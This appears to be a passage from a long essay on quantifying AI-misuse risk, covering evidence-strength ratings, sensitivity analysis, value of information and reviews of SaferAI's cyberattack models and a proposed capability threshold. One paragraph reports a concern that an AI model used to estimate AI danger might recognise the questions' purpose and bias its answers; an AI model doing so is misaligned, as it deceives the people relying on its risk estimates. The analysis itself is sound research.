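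The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change keeps its confidence ratings separate from its probability phrases, such as "very likely". Confidence depends on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence, according to *Consistent Treatment of Uncertainties in the IPCC*, a summary from the Swiss Academy of Sciences (SCNAT). Under the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010), the panel's authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then choose one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. Rating evidence and agreement separately is useful because experts can agree closely about something with little evidence behind it.

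### Scoring the running example

The original loss table came from the four numbers in the table below. Multiplying the first three gives the 0.25% yearly chance of a loss above $1 billion, and multiplying all four gives the 0.0025% chance of one above $10 billion. The scores are illustrative and assume that the company has run a small trial of its defenses, and that the other evidence comes from press reports, data on ordinary cyberattacks and judgment.

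| Input | Proxy | Data | Method | Validation | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One serious attempt every two years | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.19 |
| 10% chance that an attempt succeeds | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 5% chance that the loss then exceeds $1 billion | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 1% chance that a loss above $1 billion also exceeds $10 billion | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.13 |

The 0.0025% depends completely on the weakest input, which comes only from the lognormal shape. That input has no effect on the 0.25%. A report that used these scores might therefore give the chance of a loss above $1 billion as "0.25%, based on a small trial and two guesses, the weaker of which is the number of attempts". For losses above $10 billion, it might give no figure, or give 0.0025% with a note that an equally plausible tail would make it ten times higher. The 0.25% is unchanged, but readers now know that research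 on the number of attempts would improve it most.

Van der Sluijs and colleagues have a second set of questions for modeling choices such as the lognormal. They ask whether other experts would have made the same choice, how many alternatives there were, and whether the choice is sensitive to the analyst's interests. The lognormal would rate well on agreement among experts, because it is a common convention, but badly on the number of alternatives. The question about interests would be worth asking of any company that models its own product.

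Under Flage and Aven's criteria, all four inputs would probably count as weak. Even the success rate, which has some data, concerns criminals whose methods nobody understands well. That rating is fair, but it doesn't help a manager decide which input to improve first.

### Disagreement between raters

*Evidence assessment schemes for semi-quantitative risk analyses* (Goerlandt and Reniers, 2017) gives a hypothetical case in which two careful assessors could apply Flage and Aven's original criteria and reach different ratings. The assumptions are very reasonable and the experts agree, but there are no data and the models predict poorly. One assessor could rate the uncertainty as significant because at least one condition for that rating holds, while the other could rate it as moderate because the case lies between the two extremes.

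Flage and Aven accepted the criticism. In their revised scheme, an assessor rates each of the four aspects as strong, moderate or weak, and the worst rating becomes the overall one. This removes one ambiguity, but oddly, adding a further check can lower the overall rating. An analyst who has strong data, expert statements and assumptions, and uses no model, gets an overall rating of strong, which falls to weak if the analyst adds a crude model.

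The revised scheme also rates 65 of the 81 possible combinations as weak, 15 as moderate and only one as strong. (Goerlandt and Reniers count 64 weak and 16 moderate, each off by one.) Assessors may also interpret "much reliable data" differently. Goerlandt and Reniers call this a plausible hypothesis, citing research on how differently people interpret verbal probabilities, but they have no measurements of how often assessors disagree.

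In the energy-model workshop, experts discussed the same inputs before scoring them, and their scores still differed. For some inputs, a single low score strongly influenced the lower end of the group's range. Van der Sluijs and colleagues did not ask for a consensus, because they regard disagreement as part of the uncertainty, and their charts show the lowest and highest scores. That is sensible, but it doesn't establish whether a second panel would have put the same inputs in the dangerous corner.

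### Whether the curve should already include the doubt

A Bayesian, who treats probabilities as degrees of belief, may object that a separate rating is unnecessary. An expert who knows little about the loss from an attack should give a wider range. If the range reflects the expert's ignorance, adding a rating of "weak knowledge" counts the same ignorance twice.

Some analysts do convert ratings into wider ranges. PRé Sustainability's *Improved pedigree matrix approach for ecoinvent*, a consultancy's note about a database of the materials and emissions behind products, reports that researchers have derived the conversion factors from empirical data. The running example shows what such a conversion could do. The expert's 90% interval runs from a tenth of the median loss to ten times the median. Suppose weak evidence adds an independent error, also lognormal, with a 90% interval of its own:

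| Extra uncertainty for weak evidence | New 90% interval for the loss | Yearly chance above $1 billion | Yearly chance above $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million to $1 billion | 0.25% | 0.0025% |
| Factor of 3 | $8 million to $1.3 billion | 0.34% | 0.0075% |
| Factor of 10 | $4 million to $2.6 billion | 0.61% | 0.05% |

Widening the range gives the manager a curve they can use without having to interpret a label. But using a factor of 10 instead of 3 changes the bottom of the curve almost sevenfold, and there is no collection of AI catastrophes from which to derive the right factor. The method also leaves the 5% chance of an attack unchanged, however weak the evidence for it.

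Aven's answer starts from the Bayesian view of probability. He and Flage write a probability as P(A | K), the probability of an event A given the analyst's background knowledge K (data, models and assumptions). For a given K, they say, the probability isn't uncertain. But if K contains a false assumption, the outcome can be a surprise that the distribution did not account for.

A Bayesian can reply that the analyst should also give a probability that the background knowledge K is wrong, as in Ord and colleagues' correction for flawed arguments. That works for one or two doubtful assumptions. Flage and Aven point out that every analysis has to take some assumptions for granted, so the probabilities can never reflect all the uncertainty. But a rating also can't cover an assumption that nobody has noticed.

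Aven has a better argument about readers. In *Refining Risk Management* (2011), an article from ASIS, an association of security professionals, he says that stakeholders may not be satisfied with a probability that expresses the analysts' own judgment. The 5% combines what the expert knows with what the expert assumes, and a regulator who knows different things needs to see the two separately. Publishing every input with its range and source would meet most of this need without a rating, but few readers will go through all of that, and a short rating can show them which inputs to check.

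Some doubts also shouldn't be expressed as a probability distribution. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, reanalyzed an experiment in which language models ranked equally qualified job applicants whose names signaled different races and sexes. They counted a ranking as discriminatory if one group's selection rate was less than 80% of the other's, a common legal rule of thumb. By that standard, one model discriminated between white and Black men in 55% of cases (95% confidence interval 54% to 57%). With a cut-off of two thirds, which they based on statistical significance, it discriminated in 21%.

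The confidence interval covers only sampling error, which is tiny compared with the effect of choosing a different cut-off. Wilson and colleagues treat the choice of cut-off as a lack of knowledge and suggest an interval of about 20% to 57%. But that choice is at least partly a decision about what to call discrimination, so averaging the two results would make little sense. Wilson and colleagues also rate the knowledge behind the result as weak because the experiment greatly simplified real hiring and left out any human reviewer, and stating this in words is more useful than widening the curve.

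### Ratings that turn back into a heat map

Pedigree scores of 0 to 4 may not appeal to people who adopted simulation to get away from ratings of 1 to 5. Averaging the scores gives the step from crude speculation to an educated guess the same weight as the step from a small sample to a large one. It also lets a high score offset a low one. In the paint study, for example, some sales figures had a strength of 0.7 even though nobody had validated them. These faults do limited harm if an analyst uses the scores only to help choose which input to study next.

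They do more harm when the rating changes the risk itself. Aven and others have suggested moving a risk up one category when the knowledge behind it is weak or moderate. Under the revised criteria, that would apply to 80 of the 81 combinations. Goerlandt and Reniers show that, with three levels of risk and three of evidence, five of the nine cells become high risk and only one low. A medium risk with weak evidence gets the same label as a high risk with strong evidence, although the first may call for research and the second for a safeguard.

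Wilson and colleagues' proposed AI Risk Report Card has a similar problem. Its separate boxes for the severity of the harm, the variability of the results and the strength of knowledge are informative, but it also combines them into one verdict. For the hiring experiment, that verdict is "very high risk", based on moderate harm and high uncertainty. Yet the criteria in their appendix, which come from Aven, give moderate consequences with weak knowledge as an example of moderate risk. They may have had the most lopsided rankings in mind, but another reader could apply the same criteria and rate the risk two levels lower. Wilson and colleagues say that nobody has tested whether the card is useful.

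### What a manager can do with "1%, weak knowledge"

Suppose a report gives a 1% yearly chance of a $1 billion loss and rates the evidence for that figure as weak. A safeguard costing $8 million a year would prevent the loss. The average loss is $10 million a year, so the safeguard is narrowly worth buying on that basis. One manager might cite the weak rating as a reason to buy it, because the true chance could be higher than 1%. Another might cite the rating as a reason not to spend $8 million on a poorly supported estimate, and a third might cite it as a reason to pay for a study first.

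Flage and Aven leave this to the decision-maker, who must make "an overall review and judgement". They say that a measure can reduce risk by reducing uncertainty, even if the calculated figure hardly changes. In the running example, a monitoring system that counted serious attempts might leave the estimate at one every two years, but the estimate would then be based on a count rather than a guess. A calculation of average losses would not include this benefit unless the analyst also worked out how the information could change later decisions.

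A company could decide in advance what a weak rating requires. For example, it could require a second group to estimate a weakly supported input independently before anyone uses that input to reject a safeguard. The manager would then know what to do, but the raters would have a reason to be generous, since a weak rating would cause delay and expense. They might also take a weak rating as criticism of their work, although Wilson and colleagues point out that a careful assessment with little data can be better than a careless one with a lot. An outside group would have less reason to inflate the ratings, provided the company had to show it the sources behind each number.

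## Finding the inputs that decide the answer

A weak rating means a number could easily be wrong, but it doesn't show whether the error would matter. Hubbard responds to complaints about unverifiable inputs by arguing that an input matters only if it could change a decision. In *Explaining 'How to Measure Anything'* (Analytics, 2014), he and Douglas Samuelson say that the objective of any measurement should be a defined decision.

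Take the expert who thinks the yearly chance of an AI-assisted attack is equally likely to be 1% or 9%, and suppose the company can buy a safeguard that halves that chance. An attack costs its victims $266 million on average, so the safeguard would prevent an average of $1.3 million in losses a year if the true chance is 1%, and $12 million if it is 9%. The safeguard is worth buying in both cases if it costs $500,000 a year, and in neither if it costs $20 million. The company needs to know more about the chance only if the price is between $1.3 million and $12 million. Suppose the price is $5 million.

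### Changing one input at a time

The most common way to find out which guesses matter is to change one at a time and leave the others at their central values. With a 5% chance of attack, a loss range that ends at $1 billion and a safeguard that prevents half of attacks, the expected net gain is about $1.7 million a year. The table shows how that gain changes.

| Input changed | Low and high values | Net gain at the low value | Net gain at the high value |
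|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of attack | 1% and 9% | −$3.7 million | $7.0 million |
| Top of the loss range | $500 million and $3 billion | −$1.4 million | $14.5 million |
| Share of attacks prevented | 25% and 75% | −$1.7 million | $5.0 million |

Analysts often show these results in a tornado plot, a bar chart with the longest bar at the top. Here the longest bar would be for the upper end of the loss range.

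The table leaves out every case in which more than one guess is wrong. If all three inputs have their high values, the net gain is about $48 million, more than three times the largest figure in the table. Small errors can also combine to reverse the decision. The safeguard still pays if the chance of attack is 4% instead of 5%, or if the loss range ends at $800 million instead of $1 billion, but it loses money if both are true.

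Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, use geometry to show how much an analyst can miss by changing one input at a time. With three inputs, the possible combinations fill a cube. An analyst who starts at the center can reach the middle of each face but never a corner. All the tested points lie inside the largest sphere that fits in the cube, and that sphere fills about half the cube's volume. With ten inputs, the equivalent sphere fills 0.25% of the space. Saltelli (2016) compares this to "total blindness" about how the model behaves.

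That is too harsh for a model as simple as this one. Raising the chance from 5% to 9% multiplies the prevented loss by 1.8 whatever the other inputs are, and the other high values multiply it by 2.9 and 1.5, so a reader can work out the $48 million by multiplying the three factors. The shortcut fails when one input changes the effect of another in a more complicated way, such as when defenders improve their security after the first few attacks.

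*Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 280 highly cited papers from several fields. In 34%, the modelers tested sensitivity by changing one input at a time, and in 41% they changed several together. Changing one input at a time is adequate if the model is linear, but the reviewers could confirm linearity in fewer than one paper in ten.

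### Dividing up the uncertainty

A Monte Carlo simulation already varies every input at once, so an analyst can use its results to estimate how much of the spread comes from each input. The usual measure is the Sobol index, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. For an input X and a result Y, it is

S = Var(E[Y|X]) / Var(Y)

Var(Y) is the variance of the result, its average squared distance from its mean. E[Y|X] is the average result when X is held at a particular value and the other inputs vary. The index is the share of the variance that learning the value of X would remove, on average.

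To see how this works, suppose the average damage from an attack is also uncertain, and is equally likely to be $133 million or $400 million whatever the chance of an attack. There are then four equally likely values for the average yearly loss:

| | Damage of $133 million | Damage of $400 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of attack | $1.3 million | $4 million |
| 9% chance of attack | $12 million | $36 million |

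Measured in millions of dollars, the four values have a mean of 13.3 and a variance of about 186. The two possible losses average 2.7 if the chance of attack is 1% and 24 if it is 9%. These averages have a variance of about 114, so the index for the chance of attack is 114/186, or 61%. The index for the damage is 24%. The remaining 15% comes from the interaction between the two, since the size of the damage makes more difference when attacks are more likely.

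These percentages depend on the scale. If the analyst takes the logarithm of the yearly loss, which is natural when losses range from millions to billions, the chance accounts for 80% and the damage for 20%, using the same four values. Variance is also a crude summary of a distribution with a long tail.

Borgonovo's delta, named after the decision scientist Emanuele Borgonovo, compares whole distributions instead. If f(y) is the probability density of the result when everything varies, and f(y|X) is its density when X is known, then

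delta = ½ E[ ∫ |f(y) − f(y|X)| dy ]

Delta is 0 if learning X would not change the distribution, and it can't exceed 1. Taking logarithms of the result doesn't change delta, as *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) points out. But delta doesn't depend on how many dollars separate the possible results. In the example above, both inputs have a delta of 0.5, because learning either one rules out two of the four yearly losses.

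So, depending on the measure, the chance of attack is two and a half times as important as the damage, four times as important, or equally important. In a larger model that the 2025 review tested, switching from Sobol indices to delta changed which input ranked second. *Should statistics rescue mathematical modelling?* (2017) warns that an analyst can pick arbitrarily among the many measures available. The choice matters less when one input dominates on every measure, but *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which uses delta, found no such input in its models.

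### Where the decision flips

None of these measures uses the price of the safeguard, so they can't show whether an input affects the decision to buy it. A more direct method is to search for the value at which the decision flips. With p for the yearly chance of attack, the safeguard breaks even when

(p / 2) × $266 million = $5 million

p = 3.75%

| Input | Current estimate | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|
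| Yearly chance of attack | 5% | 3.75% |
| Top of the loss range | $1 billion | $730 million |
| Share of attacks prevented | 50% | 37.5% |

Doctors use the same method. *A decision analysis of long-term lithium treatment* varies one factor, then two together, to find the probabilities at which two treatments would be equally good.

As with the ranking of risks A and B, an expert only has to judge which side of the threshold the true value is on. That may be possible for the chance of attack, but no available evidence would let an expert choose between $730 million and $1 billion for the top of the loss range. If the company cares only about average losses, it can't tell from its estimates whether to buy this safeguard at this price.

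### What it would be worth to know

A break-even value doesn't show how likely the company is to be on the wrong side of it, or how much a mistake would cost. The expected value of perfect information takes account of both. It is the expected gain from deciding after learning the truth, minus the expected gain from deciding now. *Value of Information* (2017) credits the idea to a 1961 book by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer. With G(d, X) for the gain from decision d when the uncertain input is X, it is

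EVPI = E[max G(d, X)] − max E[G(d, X)]

where each maximum is over the available decisions. For the $5 million safeguard, with average damage back at $266 million and only the chance of attack uncertain:

| | If the chance is 1% | If the chance is 9% | Expected net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy now | −$3.7 million | $7.0 million | $1.7 million |
| Never buy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learn the chance, then decide | 0 | $7.0 million | $3.5 million |

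Knowing the true chance is therefore worth about $1.8 million a year. All of that value comes from the case where the chance is 1% and the company avoids a bad purchase. If the chance is 9%, the company would have bought the safeguard anyway.

Real research seldom gives a perfect answer, so this figure is a ceiling on what the company should pay for it, as *A Review of Methods for the Analysis of the Expected Value* (2015) explains. Suppose a study's result is either "1%" or "9%" and is right 80% of the time. After a result of "9%", the company's estimate rises to 7.4% and the company buys. After "1%", the estimate falls to 2.6% and it doesn't. The study is worth about $0.8 million a year. A study that is right only 60% of the time is worth nothing, because the estimate would still be 4.2% after a result of "1%", and the company would still buy. *Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information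 in Practice* (2019) states the general rule that new data have value when they change the best choice. Here a study has to be right about two thirds of the time to do that. If the company waited for events instead, it would take eight years without an attack to bring its estimate below 3.75%.

If several inputs are uncertain, an analyst can calculate the value of learning one while the rest remain unknown. In the four-way example, learning the chance of attack is worth $1.8 million a year and learning the damage is worth $0.8 million, but learning both is still worth only $1.8 million. The safeguard pays for itself at either damage figure if the chance of attack is 9%, and at neither if it is 1%, so a company that knows the chance doesn't need to research the damage. This wasn't apparent from the Sobol indices, because the damage by itself accounted for 24% of the variance.

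*A guide to Value of Information methods for prioritising research* (Johnson, Woodcock and colleagues, 2019) shows how the two approaches are related. If the goal is an accurate estimate rather than a choice, and the penalty for an error is its square, then the value of learning X is Var(E[Y|X]), the numerator of the Sobol formula. Sobol indices therefore suit someone who wants a better forecast, while a manager deciding whether to buy something needs the value of information for that decision.

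### Hubbard's claim about what organizations measure

Hubbard says that organizations tend to measure the inputs that matter least, a pattern he calls the measurement inversion. According to his account, reproduced in the blog post *Missing Measurements*, by 1999 he had analyzed about 20 large IT investments, each with 40 to 80 variables, and had used a spreadsheet to calculate the information value of every variable. Most had an information value of zero. The variables with high information values were routinely ones the client had never measured, while those clients spent the most time on usually had little or none. By 2014, according to the article in Analytics, his firm had seen the same pattern in more than 80 analyses.

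This evidence comes from one consultant's own models, for clients who chose to hire him, so it can't show how common the pattern is elsewhere. Some of the pattern is also to be expected, because a company that has recorded its system failures for years already knows how often they happen. Another year of records adds little, but the earlier records may have been worth collecting. Valuing each variable separately can also miss variables that matter only in combination. For example, a 4% chance of attack and an $800 million limit might together reverse a decision that neither would change alone, so learning about just one of them could seem worthless.

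The claim is still plausible for AI misuse, because a developer can measure its model's refusals much more easily than the number of criminals who would try an attack. In *Quantifying the Value of Information*, Hubbard quotes the management writer Charles Handy on US defense secretary Robert McNamara, whose officials in the Vietnam War measured whatever was easy and came to treat everything else as unimportant. Better refusal data would not help the company decide about this safeguard unless it could move the estimated chance of attack across 3.75%.

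### When the ranges are wrong

These calculations depend on the experts' ranges, which are often too narrow. Suppose the expert had said the chance of attack was either 4% or 6%, instead of 1% or 9%. The safeguard would be worth its cost at both figures, so the value of perfect information would fall from $1.8 million to zero. An overconfident expert can therefore make research look unnecessary when the company needs it.

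Johnson and colleagues recommend choosing a wide range for any input without data. If the input has little value even then, the analyst can safely ignore it. This is a good way to rule inputs out, and it weakens the objection that the ranges are guesses, because the guess only has to be wide enough. For AI misuse, though, wide ranges might leave most inputs looking important. Saltelli and colleagues also cite warnings that some modelers narrow, or "massage", their input ranges because honest ones would make the result too uncertain to use.

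A wide range for every input still doesn't cover a possibility that nobody put in the model. *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues, 2012) describes the case of Yucca Mountain, a proposed site for radioactive waste in Nevada. The safety model had 286 sub-models and assumed that water seeped down through the rock at between 0.02 and 1 millimeter a year. Researchers then found a form of chlorine from atmospheric nuclear tests at the depth of the planned repository, which implied a rate of around 3 meters a year. The modelers had treated the rock as uniform, but it had cracks that let water travel much faster. Testing values within the original range would not have revealed the mistake.

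In the running example, the lognormal shape is an assumption of this kind. If losses above $1 billion became only ten times as rare with each tenfold increase in size, up to a limit of $1 trillion, the average damage from an attack would be about $550 million instead of $266 million. The break-even chance would fall from 3.75% to 1.8%. With no limit, the average would be infinite and the calculation would justify a safeguard at any price. An analyst can treat the shape as another uncertain input, but can include only shapes that somebody has thought of.

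Correlation between inputs can also distort the ranking, even when every range is right. Sobol indices require independent inputs, according to *Uncertainty Modeling and Analysis of the European X-ray Free Electron Laser Cavities* (2019). Suppose a more capable AI model makes attacks both more likely and more damaging, so that a 1% probability always goes with $133 million in damage and a 9% probability with $400 million. Learning either input would then reveal the other, and the formula would attribute 100% of the variance to each. The average yearly loss would also rise from about $13 million to $19 million.

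Delta doesn't require independent inputs, but it can give a high score to an input that has no effect on the result. The number of news stories about AI crime would score highly if it rose and fell with the number of attacks. That score would help someone looking for warning signs but mislead them about what causes the attacks. The analyst also has to estimate the correlation. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks priced bundles of mortgages using a correlation estimated from a short period of rising house prices, which made it seem very unlikely that many borrowers would default together.

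### Sensitivity auditing

In the same 2012 paper, Saltelli and colleagues proposed sensitivity auditing, which extends the examination from a model's inputs to its purpose, its authors and the things it leaves out. Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity auditing*, give the current version as seven rules. In plain terms, an auditor should:

1. Check whether anyone is using the mathematics to impress people or discourage criticism.
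2. Hunt for assumptions, especially ones the modelers have forgotten.
3. Check whether anyone has understated or exaggerated the uncertainty.
4. Find the assumptions that could change the result before critics do.
5. Make the model open enough for outsiders to examine.
6. Ask whether it answers the right question, and whose concerns it ignores.
7. Test the uncertain inputs thoroughly, varying them together.

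In the running example, an auditor might ask who decided to measure harm only in dollars, why the model allows at most one attack a year, and whether the company that would pay for the safeguard also chose the experts. Lo Piano and colleagues want people outside the profession to take part, including journalists, whistleblowers and affected citizens.

For example, the Dutch national public health institute calculated, at a ministry's request, that overhead power lines cause 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases of childhood leukemia a year, in a country with about 110 cases. Another group of researchers, working with some of the institute's experts, later listed 35 assumptions behind the figure. The assumptions with the greatest expected influence also had the weakest pedigree scores, which would put them in the dangerous corner of van der Sluijs and colleagues' diagram. The assumption at the top of the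 list was that power lines cause leukemia at all. The ministry had told the institute to take this for granted, and varying the numbers in the calculation would not have tested it.

An audit can also end with people refusing to use a model. Researchers who examined an estimate of the costs of a large nuclear accident listed 30 calculation steps and assumptions. Stakeholders found the assumptions implausible or contentious and largely rejected the model as a policy tool.

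These cases come from supporters of the method, and they don't establish that audited models lead to better decisions. Auditing can also help people who want to prevent a decision, since every model has assumptions to dispute. Saltelli and colleagues acknowledge this danger, citing accounts of tobacco companies exaggerating the uncertainty about smoking and of industry doing the same to resist stricter limits on exposure to beryllium, a toxic metal. An AI developer could use the same tactic against a safeguard it disliked.

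The break-even search offers some protection against objections because it shows how large an error they would have to reveal to change the answer. For the $500,000-a-year version of the safeguard, critics who dispute only the chance of attack would have to argue that it is below about 0.4%. Critics who also dispute the damage would have to show that the average yearly loss is below $1 million.

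## What quantified models of AI misuse have shown

The running example covers one kind of attack with only a few guesses. SaferAI's *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, published in December 2025, presents nine much larger models of AI-assisted cyberattacks in enough detail for outsiders to see which objections apply to them. The scenarios range from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to governments stealing secrets.

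For each scenario, the researchers multiply four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. If 50 groups each made 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeeded, and each success cost $200,000, the expected damage would be $10 million a year. If AI raised every factor by half, the damage would rise about fivefold.

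The researchers first set a baseline for each factor, which is its value if AI gives attackers no real help. They took the baselines from police and security-company data, news reports and past cases, and had an expert review each risk model. They then estimated how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model able to solve a given benchmark task. The tasks came from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software flaws. Finally, they combined the estimates in a Monte Carlo simulation.

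No data connect success on a benchmark puzzle with the number of crimes, so this step depends entirely on judgment. The AI systems of late 2025 raised estimated risk most in the email-fraud scenario, but neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people. The estimate came from a general belief that AI helps criminals research their victims and write personalized messages. That belief is plausible, but a better Cybench score would be poor evidence for it.

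### Nine experts and one scenario

Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small businesses. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert had to provide about 50 sets of estimates, covering ten factors and five tasks per benchmark, and then revise them after a group discussion under the IDEA protocol. The process takes weeks or months, which helps explain why SaferAI did it only once.

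The researchers had no true values to compare with the answers, so they checked whether experts were less sure when they disagreed with the group. For each expert, they calculated the correlation between how wide the expert's ranges were and how far the best guesses were from the group's average. An expert who gives wide ranges when far from the others and narrow ranges when close to them gets a correlation near 1. The nine experts' correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38. Some experts were apparently just as confident when they disagreed with everyone as when they agreed. This is a reason to suspect overconfidence, but it doesn't measure it, because an expert who disagrees with the group might be right.

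The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. So the estimates were least certain for the most capable AI, which matters most for catastrophic risk.

Anchoring is harder to assess because SaferAI did not run a comparison that would show how strong it was. SaferAI gave the experts its finished baseline figures, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have pulled the experts' opinions toward them. The experts also saw all the task descriptions together, which may have encouraged them to give steadily higher figures for harder tasks. One expert apparently ignored the baseline and gave an estimate a third of its size.

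### Language models in place of experts

For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in place of the panel. The researchers told it to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. The researchers also ran the model on the ransomware scenario to compare its answers with those of the nine people.

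The language model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human panel's on average, but its estimates of quantities were as much as 70% lower. Multiplying the factors compounds these gaps, and in some cases the increase in total risk based on the human panel's estimates was more than ten times the increase based on the language model's.

The language model's estimates also contained a logical error. SaferAI instructed the model to assume that attackers had an AI able to solve a given task and every easier one, so a harder task should never mean less help for attackers. But for some factors, the model gave a lower estimate for the harder task.

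Narrow ranges can distort a whole model. In two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, the simulation found that the AI of the time reduced risk. The language model's explanations partly support this, since they mention that unreliable tools can mislead skilled attackers. But the language model also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which by itself lowers the mean. In the running example, narrowing the loss range from $10 million–$1 billion to $30 million–$330 million leaves the median at about $100 million but cuts the mean from $266 million to about $130 million. Someone who saw only the result might think that AI had made attacks less damaging.

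In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested language models on questions with known answers. (Fritz also worked on the SaferAI study.) They gave a panel of simulated experts the scores of all but one AI agent on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked for the missing score. With two leading models as the experts, the correlation between estimated and actual scores was between 0.91 and 0.98 on three benchmarks, and the average error was about five percentage points. Guessing the average of the other scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points. Most of the accuracy disappeared when they removed the names of the agents and benchmarks, so the estimates relied on information the models already had about the agents, not just on patterns in the scores.

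That is good evidence that language models can judge how well an AI agent will do on a test, but much weaker evidence that they can judge how many criminals will use it. The simulated experts gave a plausible range with each estimate, and these ranges contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading the ranges as calibrated intervals. On one benchmark, the largest errors came when the hidden agent was better than every agent the panel had seen, which is the usual situation for someone assessing a new model.

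Their work also supports the defenders' claim that explicit estimates let people find the source of a disagreement. When their simulated panels gave systematically different answers from SaferAI's human experts, Lorenz and Fritz read the written reasons and found that the question did not make clear what to assume. With a clearer question, the estimates became consistent. The human answers were already known by then, so this agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement on the first attempt would have been.

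Using AI to estimate the danger of AI may also be circular. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) raise this concern in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, their report on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modeling and governance. They warn that an AI estimator may share the blind spots of the AI it assesses, since both are the same kind of system, and that a more capable estimator might recognize the purpose of the questions and bias its answers. SaferAI's language model gave lower figures than most people did, which could reflect either bias or caution. The SaferAI researchers think its answers resemble those of the more conservative human experts. As long as nobody can check the answers against real attacks, the objection stands for eight of the nine scenarios.

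### Average damage and the chance of a disaster

SaferAI's curves are also easy to misread. They show the estimators' uncertainty about a scenario's average yearly damage, not the chance of a year with extreme damage. In the running example, the average is about $13 million a year. A similar curve might put it between $3 million and $60 million, but a reader couldn't work out from the curve that the chance of a loss above $1 billion is 0.25%.

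For ransomware against small businesses, the total damage each year is close to the average because there are thousands of separate attacks. But for a rare attack on a power grid, the actual damage would be zero in most years and far above the average in a year with an attack.

The simulation also draws each quantity from a distribution with a fixed upper limit, so it can't produce a loss far larger than the estimators had in mind. The researchers acknowledge that damage per attack probably has a fat tail, that experts can't easily account for extreme cases when estimating an average, and that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability of exceeding a given loss. They recommend modeling the tail separately. Their current models avoid false precision about the largest losses mainly because they don't estimate them.

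The researchers call their results illustrative and do not recommend using the exact numbers for decisions. They had hoped to find which factor most needed research, but no single factor explained the uncertainty.

### A threshold built on the authors' own inputs

A second group has tried to connect estimates like these to a decision. Leading AI companies have published capability thresholds that differ too much for outsiders to compare easily. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common minimum. For cyberattacks, it estimates how much damage a model would add each year under different rules about who can use it, and compares the result with $1 billion.

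One model of AI-enabled cybercrime starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. It divides the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack, then assumes how much AI adds to each. For ransomware against large companies, for example, it starts with 50,000 attempts a year and assumes that AI adds 10% more, that 60% of the extra attempts succeed and that each success costs $4 million. The added losses come to $12 billion a year.

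They acknowledge that they chose nearly all of these inputs themselves, apart from the $500 billion. They also adjusted the ten baseline figures so that they would add up to the right total. The table shows their results for a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026.

| Who can use the model | If cybercrime costs $100 billion | $500 billion | $1 trillion |
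|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with freely downloadable weights | $27 billion | $136 billion | $272 billion |
| Anyone, through the company's servers | $14 billion | $68 billion | $136 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |

The conclusion about public access holds across the whole range and under large changes to other inputs. If better AI defenses canceled all the extra low-skill crime, about $18 billion of the $68 billion would remain, or just under $4 billion at the lowest baseline. Even if the baseline were only the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024, which Anterola and colleagues regard as a lower limit, public access would add more than $2 billion.

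The conclusion is so robust because it is a weak claim. One billion dollars is 0.2% of $500 billion, so the conclusion is only that public access to a highly capable AI model would increase the cost of cybercrime by more than 0.2%. Many people would accept that without a quantitative risk model, although someone who thinks AI helps defenders more than attackers could still reject it.

The result for vetted customers is below $1 billion in every column, but it is much less robust. It assumes that vetting reduces exposure from the least skilled criminals to 0.1% of its level under public access, and exposure from states to 9%. Nobody has measured either figure. If vetting let through about three times as much misuse as assumed, the central estimate would exceed $1 billion. Anterola and colleagues call this result sensitive to their assumptions, and treat the reduction needed to stay below $1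 billion, to about 1.5% of public exposure, as a target for auditors to check.

The comparison with $1 billion has two further problems. First, the figure comes from a California law about damage from a single incident, while the risk model adds up a year of mostly small frauds, as Anterola and colleagues acknowledge. Second, the same calculation gives about $50 billion for an earlier AI model that couldn't complete a simulated attack. If the estimates for both AI models are far above $1 billion, the threshold can't be used to tell which of them needs new safeguards.

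They therefore base their proposed threshold on a simulated attack on a company's network instead. A developer would have to add safeguards once its model could complete every step of the attack within a fixed computing budget. They say this rule would stand even if the dollar figures changed. To keep it from depending on one lucky run, they require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But with the method they chose, any success puts the lower end above zero, so a single run can still trigger the rule. One success in ten attempts, for example, gives a lower end of 0.25%.

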